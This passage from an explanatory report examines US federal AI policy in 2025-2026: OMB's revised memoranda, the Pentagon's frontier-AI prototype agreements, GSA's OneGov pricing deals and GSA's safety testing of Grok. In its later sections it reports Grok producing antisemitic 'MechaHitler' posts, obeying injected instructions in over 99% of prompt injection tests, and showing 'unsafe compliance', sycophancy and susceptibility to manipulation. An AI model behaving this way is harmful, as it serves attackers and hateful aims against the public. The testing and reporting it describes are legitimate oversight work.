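Some changes made the rules more demanding. The impact assessment now had to include costs and expected savings, and the official who accepted the risk had to sign it. But OMB also told agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and it dropped the instruction not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. An agency still had to stop using a high-impact application if it could not properly reduce the risks.

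OMB also shortened the list of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It removed election infrastructure, various uses in education, emotion detection, child custody decisions and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Many uses in policing, immigration, health care, federal employment and benefits remained. A use no longer on the list can still meet the general definition of high-impact, which includes effects on access to education, but the agency has to recognize that it does.

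A change in wording may matter more for chat assistants. M-24-10 applied its presumption to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a decision on the list, while the presumption in M-25-21 covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. If a benefits officer reads a chatbot's summary of a claim along with parts of the file, the summary might significantly influence the outcome without being a principal basis for it. M-24-10 required the agency to document why such a use did not need the minimum practices, but under M-25-21 the agency may never have to consider whether it needs them.

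### Who can decide that the practices do not apply

The rules for waivers hardly changed. A chief AI officer could still waive a practice on the same two grounds, with the same duties to report and publish each waiver. The officer could not delegate this power and had to confirm every year that each waiver was still valid.

M-25-21 made it easier for agencies to decide that an application on the list was not high-impact. Under Young's memorandum, the chief AI officer had to make that decision and report it to OMB. M-25-21 lets another "appropriate agency official" make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision only if it asks. The chief AI officer can still reverse the decision, and the agency must publish a summary. But an official who wants to avoid the minimum practices now has an easier option than requesting a waiver, and it removes all of the practices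 at once.

Agencies can also use the exemption for pilots to avoid the minimum practices, though they must still follow them where practicable. The chief AI officer must certify and track each pilot, and people affected should be able to opt out when possible. The pilot must also be of "limited scale and duration", but OMB set no maximum number of users or months. Agencies often introduce frontier models through pilots, so the exemption applies when they know least about how a model will perform. It also lets them learn from limited use before they expand it, provided that they then end the pilot or carry out the full review.

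For a year, no application had to meet the new requirements. OMB had rescinded M-24-10, and agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following its replacement. Agencies could keep their 2024 safeguards, but OMB no longer required them to. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that agencies should refine their existing work instead of throwing it out. During that year, civilian agencies gained access to the leading chat assistants at almost no cost.

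### New rules for buying AI

The second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), replaced OMB's 2024 purchasing rules. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025 (180 days after April 3), and to existing contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date.

Before buying an AI system, an agency must bring together staff from the relevant offices and identify reasonably foreseeable uses. It must then judge, as far as practicable, whether any are likely to be high-impact. This partly addresses the problem that chat assistants come without a defined purpose, but the agency cannot anticipate every use, especially if employees can build their own tools.

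Contracts must permanently prohibit vendors from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. OMB also told agencies to favor American AI and to avoid depending on a single vendor by considering whether they could move their data and connect other products. This was sensible advice given the Defense Department's later difficulty replacing Claude, but M-25-22 does not apply to national security systems.

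Another exclusion covers common commercial products with embedded AI. OMB's example is a word processor that uses AI to correct grammar. ChatGPT would fall under the memorandum because AI is its main purpose. A frontier model that a vendor adds to ordinary office software might be excluded, even if employees use it for similar tasks.

Brookings points out that OMB memoranda bind agencies, not their contractors. A vendor has to follow these rules only if the agency writes them into the contract or the government changes its purchasing regulations.

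### The arguments over speed and safeguards

The administration thought federal agencies were adopting AI too slowly. In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a "widening gap" on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." In M-25-21, OMB argued that good governance could speed up adoption by giving staff clear rules and making specific officials responsible for decisions. It wanted the fewest requirements that would still make AI trustworthy, with precautions proportionate to the risk.

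OpenAI's long wait for FedRAMP security authorization supports the complaint about slow approvals, but M-25-21 did not replace that process. The case for relaxing use-case reviews is weaker, because the practices in M-24-10 had been mandatory for only four months, which was little time to learn whether they prevented harm or delayed useful projects.

In March, ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), a letter signed by a coalition of researchers and advocacy groups, had urged OMB to preserve the old memorandum's transparency and safety protections. The ACLU welcomed OMB's decision to keep monitoring, human oversight and appeals, but criticized it for dropping express notice when an AI system contributes to a harmful decision. Without that notice, the right to appeal is weaker, because people may not know that there is an AI output to challenge.

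Wildgen, in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, argued that AI products that violate civil rights are faulty, so removing explicit civil rights guidance would also make government AI work less well. This argument appeals to the administration's own goal of effective AI. A benefits system that makes more errors for one group is inaccurate as well as unfair, and OMB dropped tests designed to find such errors.

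Others emphasized how much had survived. Friedler and Selbst called the downgrading of bias and equity one of the two biggest changes, but found the continuity more striking. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 and so has some reason to see its influence in the new version, though Brookings independently reached a similar view. In Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), Manoj Saxena of the Responsible AI Institute welcomed the continuity but regretted the loss of protection against unauthorized copies of a person's likeness.

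They are right about the structure, but its effect depends on officials recognizing which applications are high-impact, and OMB gave them more room to decide that one isn't. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the core requirements remained "on paper" but that it was unclear how faithfully agencies would follow them. He was particularly worried about the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, which reportedly planned to use AI.

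### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Another objection was that M-25-21 left out earlier guidance on testing models. In 2024, OMB had encouraged agencies to require testing in contracts for generative AI and to ask for the results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This was only a recommendation, but it was one of the few places where the civilian rules connected buying a model to evaluating it. Goodman's *Accelerating AI in the US Government* argued that the Biden memorandum had tried to use federal demand to advance the science of trustworthy AI, and that the Trump administration seemed to see such work as an obstacle to adoption.

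In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name reflected the administration's emphasis on helping American companies compete, and Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI was still the industry's main government contact for voluntary model testing, with a focus on national security risks. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems.

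## Summer 2025: the Defense Department's contracts with four AI developers

Until mid-2025 the Defense Department often reached frontier models through other companies' products, such as Palantir's software. That summer its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements directly with the developers. It announced an agreement with OpenAI on June 16. On July 14 it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each agreement was worth up to $200 million.

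### What the department committed to

A ceiling is the most the department can spend under an agreement, not an amount it has promised to pay. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that spending would reach the full $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option. At signing, the department committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the company's $200 million ceiling, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal awards. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* lists the same amount for Anthropic.

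A third entry, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, lists identical terms for a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. This is probably the xAI award, since the date and purpose match, but the entry does not mention xAI. If Google's terms were the same, the department had committed about $8 million in total.

The OpenAI award initially looked firmer than most large Pentagon technology contracts, which tend to spread uncertain spending over many years. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) made this comparison because the department expected the work to finish by July 2026. The department later extended the agreement to June 2027, and HigherGov showed only about $2 million committed at the end of March 2026. The full $200 million would have been 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the time.

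The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are prototype "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that falls outside the government's main purchasing rules. Anthropic's runs for two years, to July 2027. The contract documents for Google and xAI also call for prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), so those two agreements are probably other transactions too.

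An OpenAI spokesperson said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. Federal law lets the department sign such an agreement without a new competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. A $2 million experiment could therefore grow into a large program without the department reconsidering its choice of supplier.

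### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of actions toward a goal. In Breaking Defense's example of planning a vacation, a generative model can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can book the hotels with your credit card. In a military supply office, an agent might check the stock, pick a supplier and order parts that are running low.

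An AI agent may take several steps before anyone checks its work, whereas a person usually reads a chat assistant's answer before acting on it. An agent's early mistake can therefore affect all its later steps. Agents also need access to databases and other software, so an attacker who manipulates one can do more damage. Testers have to examine whole sequences of actions, including the points at which a person could intervene, as well as the accuracy of single answers.

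A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the agents would complete mundane tasks. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI safety specialist who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, doubts that such tasks are necessarily low-risk. She argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that small errors in administrative work can build up and eventually distort intelligence or military decisions.

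CDAO listed warfighting, intelligence, business and "enterprise information systems" as areas for the work but named no particular missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department had previously expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaign planning, logistics and data collection. The contract papers, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, also mention cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The last term could mean an armed drone, a supply vehicle or software, so it does not show that any developer agreed to build a weapon.

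OpenAI (2025) emphasized administrative uses, such as helping military families get health care and making sense of purchasing data, along with cyber defense, while the department's notice of OpenAI's award put "warfighting" first. Anthropic planned prototypes fine-tuned, or further trained, on the department's data. Google offered its AI chips, its Agentspace product for building agents, and its cloud infrastructure, parts of which were already approved for secret and top secret data (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). xAI announced that it would build custom models for classified settings and supply security-cleared engineers (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

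None of the four developers appears to have published an account of a finished prototype. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis for AI tools now running on the department's classified networks.

### What the companies and the department exchanged

According to the contract papers, the companies agreed to advise on the department's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform, and join exercises that simulate real situations. Google also agreed to brief the department on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's plans for adopting AI, and datasets for testing models on defense tasks.

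The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future models. As reasons, the contracts cite the developers' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and their knowledge of upcoming models. Developers know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can. But Khlaaf told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favored speculative dangers that suit the companies. She prefers independent assessments. The forecasts could still be useful if the department had enough testers of its own to check them.

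### What the department checked before the awards

HigherGov lists the OpenAI and Anthropic awards as "competed" but does not give the number of bidders. CDAO does not appear to have published its selection criteria or any test that a model had to pass. It said it had used its own contracting authority and presented this as proof that defense purchasing could keep pace with new technology.

DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done before the awards to establish that the models could be trusted for defense work. A defense official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models "as part of" the prototyping and was applying "risk management practices" throughout, but declined to elaborate. By this account, the main risk assessment would come after the awards, though the official did not rule out earlier tests.

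The evidence for Anthropic is better than for the other three developers because each new Claude model is evaluated before operational use. As far as the public record shows, those evaluations were not a condition of the July award.

The government's AI rules applied to the use of AI rather than the signing of contracts. Even once a prototype was in use, OMB's minimum practices were not yet binding, and the national security framework's minimum practices covered only high-impact uses.

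Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, thought CDAO had missed an easy opportunity to explain itself. He told DefenseScoop that officials could have said they would work with the companies on testing, without revealing anything sensitive. Shanahan was happy for the department to experiment, but he wanted it to see the companies' internal test results and run its own tests before operational use. He also asked whether the companies had shared their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because they would let the government examine a model much more thoroughly.

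Khlaaf said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the department had spent on the four awards, and that published results suggested the models would fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She also believed that some testing should come before any experiments. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model on military data, an attacker may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's outputs. Anthropic was planning to fine-tune models on military data.

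The department had a reasonable case for signing the contracts before testing, since a prototype has to be built before it can be tested. The case is weaker because models were already in use outside experiments before the tests were done. In the July announcement, CDAO said it was already providing commercial models to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff through an Army system. It had also embedded models in several data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, so operational access was expanding alongside the prototypes.

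Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it conducts "rigorous safety testing" and that Claude ranked well on public tests of honesty and resistance to jailbreaks. It also cited its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. None of this shows how well Claude performs military tasks. Anthropic said it does not share its model weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

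### Cuts to the operational testing office

Weeks before the first award, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's main source of independent advice on whether weapons work. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures in weapons such as the M16 rifle. It oversees tests under realistic combat conditions and reports to both the secretary and Congress.

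On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to a defense official cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports a cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. The 126 figure presumably includes vacant posts.

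Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the change would return the office to the role Congress intended and place more trust in the military services.

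A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who had conducted the review, why 30 was the right number, or where the savings estimate came from. The former official also worried about the department's ability to test AI and autonomous systems. With less supervision, the services might take shortcuts, and a shortage of testers could delay programs. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

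The auditors' findings a year later largely supported the critics. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The letter also cites GAO's finding that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026. By then Congress had passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

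The office concentrates on major weapons programs, and there is no sign that it would have reviewed prototype agreements worth $2 million each, so the cuts do not explain why the four AI awards came with so little visible testing. The cuts matter more if agents from such prototypes later become part of a weapon or a command system. GAO was also concerned that the services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing, and the AI agreements were for prototypes too.

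### Questions about xAI's selection

xAI attracted the most suspicion, partly because its chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic posts days before the award. In September 2025 Warren wrote to Hegseth citing a former Pentagon contracting official, who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. The letter is summarized in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). A press report on the senator's website, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), adds that nobody had considered xAI for such a contract before March.

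Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in the first months of 2025, and Warren said he had access to sensitive contracting data there. She asked whether officials had discussed the award with him and whether DOGE had reviewed it. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the department would use Grok, and who would be accountable if it failed. Her deadline was September 24, but no reply from the department appears to be public. In July the department had told Fortune it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies.

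A late addition could reflect favoritism, but the department may simply have wanted another supplier. Trump and Musk had fallen out publicly in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. That makes a personal favor from the president less likely, but it does not rule out earlier influence on officials. The form of the agreements does little to settle the question, since an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that other transactions cut red tape but are also well suited to "sweetheart deals".

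### What the developers allowed

OpenAI said all uses under its agreement had to follow its usage policies, which prohibited using its models to develop or operate weapons. This would have excluded weapons development but not intelligence analysis or operational planning. CDAO had said in 2024 that weapons development was one of the areas where it wanted to apply AI.

Anthropic promised "strict usage policies" in its announcement but did not list them. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare still applied. The company and the Pentagon split over these bans in early 2026.

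Earlier in 2025, Google had dropped a pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly intended to injure people. The pledge was a company principle, so its removal does not show what Google's contract permitted. It is also unclear what limits, if any, xAI placed on the Pentagon's use of Grok.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies' close involvement in defense work casts doubt on the limits they say they impose. That involvement could also help a developer enforce its limits, because engineers working alongside military users may learn of uses on classified networks that the company cannot otherwise see.

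## August 2025 onward: one-dollar deals for civilian agencies and the testing of Grok

On August 5, 2025, three weeks after the Defense Department announced its agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule, the catalogue from which agencies buy at pre-negotiated prices. The next day it announced that agencies could use ChatGPT for a year for $1. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and xAI had made similar offers. GSA also opened USAi, a platform where federal staff could try models from several developers, and set up a team to test how the models behave. The team's work on xAI's chatbot Grok shows unusually clearly how a government buyer tests a model. GSA ended up selling Grok to other agencies but keeping it off USAi.

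### The OneGov deals

Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices. President Trump ordered a consolidation of federal purchasing in March 2025, and GSA launched OneGov the next month to negotiate once for the whole government. In Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, described the approach as using "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point".

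GSA struck nearly two dozen OneGov deals in about nine months, with companies as varied as Microsoft and Uber, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. These were the main offers of frontier models:

| Developer | Price per agency | Products | Original length | Who could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise | One year | Executive branch |
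| Anthropic | $1 | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | Up to one year | All three branches |
| Google | $0.47 | Gemini for Government | Through 2026 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | $0.42 | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |

The developers added training or technical help. OpenAI also said in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) that it would not train its models on agencies' data. GSA explained that Congress and the courts could get Claude at the same price but had to buy it through their own contracts.

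GSA promoted the xAI offer as its cheapest and longest. It also mentioned an "upgrade path" to Grok subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels. This suggests that the 42-cent version did not meet those security standards, so an agency with sensitive data would probably have needed a more expensive product.

### What the schedule listing required

A product joins the schedule once GSA and the seller, often a reseller, agree on prices and contract terms. When GSA listed the first three products, Gruenbaum said the agency was looking for models that put truthfulness and accuracy first and were free from "ideological bias", a goal of the administration's AI Action Plan (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). GSA does not appear to have published any test that a model had to pass to join.

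xAI's paperwork suggests that no such test was necessary. On the website of Carahsoft, a large government reseller, FedScoop found an xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", as it reported in *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. The document contained changes often made for government customers, such as leaving a clause on indemnification blank. In July, xAI announced that agencies could buy its products through the schedule. GSA's safety team had not finished evaluating Grok by then, and was still working on it in August.

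The product did not need a FedRAMP certificate to be listed either. ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale for $1 five months before FedRAMP certified it, and that first certification was only at the Low level. Agencies that bought it during those five months had to judge the security risk without a certificate.

Most of the checking was therefore still up to the agencies buying the models. Each had to sign its own authorization to operate, decide which data staff could enter, connect the model to its systems and identify any high-impact uses. Lawrence Hale, a GSA official, told FedScoop that data use, integration and deployment remain agency responsibilities. A person involved in suppliers' talks with GSA said that during deployment no one from GSA acts as "a hall monitor in the room".

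Low prices may also have affected the security reviews. People familiar with the deals told FedScoop that the offers seemed designed to get agencies to authorize the technology sooner, and that GSA was considering a faster FedRAMP process for participating companies. A $1 price could help a service show demand from five large agencies, which is one of FedRAMP's criteria for priority.

Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called buying through OneGov a "no-brainer" and asked why 50 agencies should each negotiate for similar services. But Mike Horton, formerly the acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, argued that agencies use the same product for very different jobs, and that a general contract makes it harder for each agency to hold the supplier to what that agency needs.

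### Half-price access from October 2026

The $1 offers and Google's 47-cent offer were due to end on September 30, 2026. On September 10, GSA announced a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI, running from October 1 to the end of 2028. Agencies now pay for what they use, with a 50% discount on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They pay no access fee and have no minimum order or spending requirement. Congress, the federal courts, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

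Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month and named GPT-6 Astra among the models on offer. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's OneGov page lists further terms. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the parties will assess progress after a year. The page also lists "most-favored pricing" protections, which normally mean that comparable customers cannot get a lower price.

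Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, and on October 27 it agreed to a 40% discount, again with usage-based payment. Wilkinson (2026) reported that day in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Google's offer would last until November 15 and that no details of a replacement were available.

Under the $1 deals, an agency paid the same however much its staff used the model. Usage-based pricing gives managers a reason to ask whether a particular use is worth paying for, though that question is about cost, not risk. It also makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which complains that suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, who warns that a few heavy users can run up a large share of the bill.

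AI agents will probably make costs even less predictable, since an agent that works through dozens of steps uses far more tokens than answering one question from an employee. Gruenbaum told Fox Business in 2025 that agencies would start with help desks and call centers and later make their processes "very agentic".

With usage data from every agency, GSA could see how much the government as a whole relies on a supplier, which reviews of individual use cases do not show. But token counts alone would not show whether an agency was using AI to summarize meetings or to decide claims.

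### Savings and dependence on suppliers

GSA estimates that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA did not say in its announcement what price it was comparing against. If it used list prices, the total includes discounts on licenses that agencies would never have bought at full price. A better test comes from Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, who told FedScoop that a deal is good only if an agency gets something it needs "for less than you were willing to pay for it".

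The number of people is uncertain too. The federal government has fewer than 3.5 million civilian employees, so the figure must include others, such as military personnel, or count some people more than once. It also measures access rather than use.

Anthropic estimates in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that the new discounts will save the government $1 billion. To save that much at 40% off, customers would have to pay $1.5 billion for Claude services with a list price of $2.5 billion. The estimate therefore implies large spending on a product that agencies had been getting for $1.

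These totals leave out the value of the models' work, which could be considerable. OpenAI cites a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees saved an average of 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Anthropic describes a federal security team that used Claude Mythos to find and fix a serious vulnerability in about two days, after a human tester had missed it a month earlier. Both companies chose favorable examples, but benefits like these are a stronger argument for the deals than a discount from list price.

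The main objection is that cheap access now will weaken agencies' bargaining position later. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, made this argument in a March 2026 paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. She thinks staff habits may be a bigger problem than technical lock-in, where an agency's systems work with only one product. Staff get used to a tool and build up projects in it, and most people would rather keep using it than move their work. Federal purchasing rules already warn against below-cost entry prices because a supplier may recover its losses once the customer depends on it.

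Horton said more bluntly that suppliers wanted agencies to build their workflows around a $1 product so that they would still be stuck with it when the price became "a million dollars a minute". Dudley's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026) compares the AI discounts with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government in the early 2020s, and draws the lesson that free offers come with costs. Murphy replied to the complaint about hidden costs by pointing out that an agency would also have to pay for integration and maintenance if it bought the license at full price.

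The first renewals were much better than Horton feared. Agencies got large discounts with no minimum spend, so they can reduce their use or switch without penalty. But each discount is a percentage of a price the developer sets, so if OpenAI raises its prices for everyone, a most-favored customer may have to pay more too.

Agencies' experience with Claude also suggests that they were not yet locked in. When Trump ordered them to stop using it in February 2026, civilian agencies did so quickly, even though the $1 offer had been available for six months. Stopping may be harder next time, because use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic.

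If an agency withdraws a popular AI tool, employees may turn to unapproved products. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using unsanctioned AI tools. This is a reason to give staff an approved alternative, but it also means that an agency cannot count on ending AI use just by letting a contract expire.

A commentary in Lawfare raises a broader concern about expertise. It argues that earlier privatization replaced public employees with contractors' employees, while AI replaces both with privately developed systems, further eroding the civil service's influence. Lower prices do not address this concern and could speed up the change.

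### USAi and its safety team

GSA gave its own employees a chatbot called GSAi in March 2025, with models from several developers. In August it launched USAi, a shared version that other agencies could experiment with for free. GSA had said earlier that if it offered the chatbot to other agencies, it would remain responsible for the infrastructure.

USAi used to be free, but since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, as Bracken (2026) reports in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argues that USAi saves agencies from authorization processes that can take months. GSA handles the purchasing and testing so that agency teams can "rapidly turn the key". Palmer also says GSA is moving from small pilots to broader "operational use", which makes it more important to know what its tests cover.

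In FedScoop's August 2025 article *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described how the agency approves AI models. GSA approves them in "families" of related models from one developer. Its safety team first tests how well the models perform tasks and withstand attacks, and whether they produce harmful output such as hate speech. A safety board then reviews the results and considers whether the family meets GSA's standards. Whitman also wanted to know whether models do what their developers advertise to agencies.

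The team tests each model in several configurations. It first removes the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it) to see how the model behaves on its own. It then adds an ordinary system prompt, and finally a "negative" one meant to provoke bad behavior. Comparing the results helps the team work out whether a problem comes from the model or its instructions. It also shows how much an agency would depend on its own system prompt to keep the model safe.

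Approving whole model families saves time when developers release new models every few months, but a new model can behave quite differently from others in its family. GSA has not published its pass marks or results. It is also unclear how different a new model has to be before the team tests it again.

A model family that passes becomes a candidate for GSA's platform, though Whitman would not speculate about whether GSA would use Grok. Passing does not replace an agency's authorization to operate or the review of a high-impact use. For example, a model that rarely produces hate speech may still misread medical records, so an agency that wants to use it for disability claims would need to test it on that task.

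### How GSA tested Grok

Some officials promoted Grok inside the government before GSA began evaluating it. Staff from Musk's DOGE told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok even though the department had not approved it, according to Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. GSA employees met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025. GSA's leaders then allegedly rushed staff to make Grok available, according to *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says* (Belanger, 2025), which is based on emails and interviews that Wired gathered.

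In July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted conspiracy theories about people with Jewish surnames. Its system prompt had apparently contained a new instruction, later removed, to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologized and blamed an update to its code. GSA's leaders still seemed interested in a deal, and staff had to explain to them what Grok had been posting, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* (2025). GSA then abruptly dropped Grok from the planned offering.

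Grok was also missing from USAi when the platform launched in August. GSA told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination". Whitman said the team would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to the safety board.

GSA had little published safety information about Grok. xAI had released Grok 4 that July without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a major model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). CyberScoop reported on tests by the security company SplxAI. Without a system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% and 18%. Grok also obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker slips commands into the text that a model reads.

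On September 25, GSA announced its agreement with xAI. A GSA official described the testing in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team had tried to reproduce the July outputs in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for systematic biases and searched for the cause of the problems. It sent its results to the Office of the Chief Data Officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. The official said GSA was still monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks.

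This was more scrutiny than the schedule listing seems to have involved, and the team was right to look for a cause, not just check whether xAI had removed the offending instruction. But the process was not very independent, because data scientists from the Chief Data Officer's office helped run the tests, the same office made the decision, and GSA was also negotiating the deal. The agreement also included Grok 4 Fast, which the official did not mention among the models tested. GSA may have tested it separately or treated it as part of an approved model family.

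More than 30 advocacy groups wrote to OMB to object to the use of Grok, arguing that it conflicted with the administration's own policy against ideological bias in government AI. This was awkward for GSA, which had used that policy to explain what it wanted from models on its schedule.

### The "unsafe compliance" finding

A less favorable assessment became public in February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team had circulated a report on Grok's safety problems to top agency officials. The team wrote that the failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. In other words, Grok was too willing to carry out harmful requests when it ran without protective instructions or filters. Futurism's summary of the Journal's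 reporting adds that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the warnings reached GSA head Ed Forst.

The finding fits the earlier evidence. SplxAI had seen the same weakness in Grok 4 when it ran without a system prompt, and Musk said after the July episode that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The Journal's sources also said that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 had found security concerns particular to Grok. But officials considered Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. A model that readily plays a hostile role may be useful for war games and still be a poor choice for a general assistant.

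The February report may be consistent with the September decision. GSA's guidelines may have allowed Grok 4 only with safeguards, while the February report described how Grok behaved without them. The team may also have used harder tests or examined newer versions. GSA has published neither the guidelines nor the test results, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA "rigorously" evaluates frontier models, including xAI's, through a comprehensive internal review. He said that GSA had followed established procedures and was determined to keep Grok "on schedule", which probably refers to GSA's catalogue. In his statement, he did not dispute the finding or say how GSA had responded to it. Musk and xAI did not reply to the Journal's request for comment.

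### Why GSA sold Grok but kept it off USAi

After the September agreement, the news report *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed Grok's absence from USAi to continuing internal safety tests. In February 2026, the Journal's sources still gave safety concerns as the main reason. By then, GSA staff had been told to put xAI's logo on the platform, and it appeared there even though users could not select Grok.

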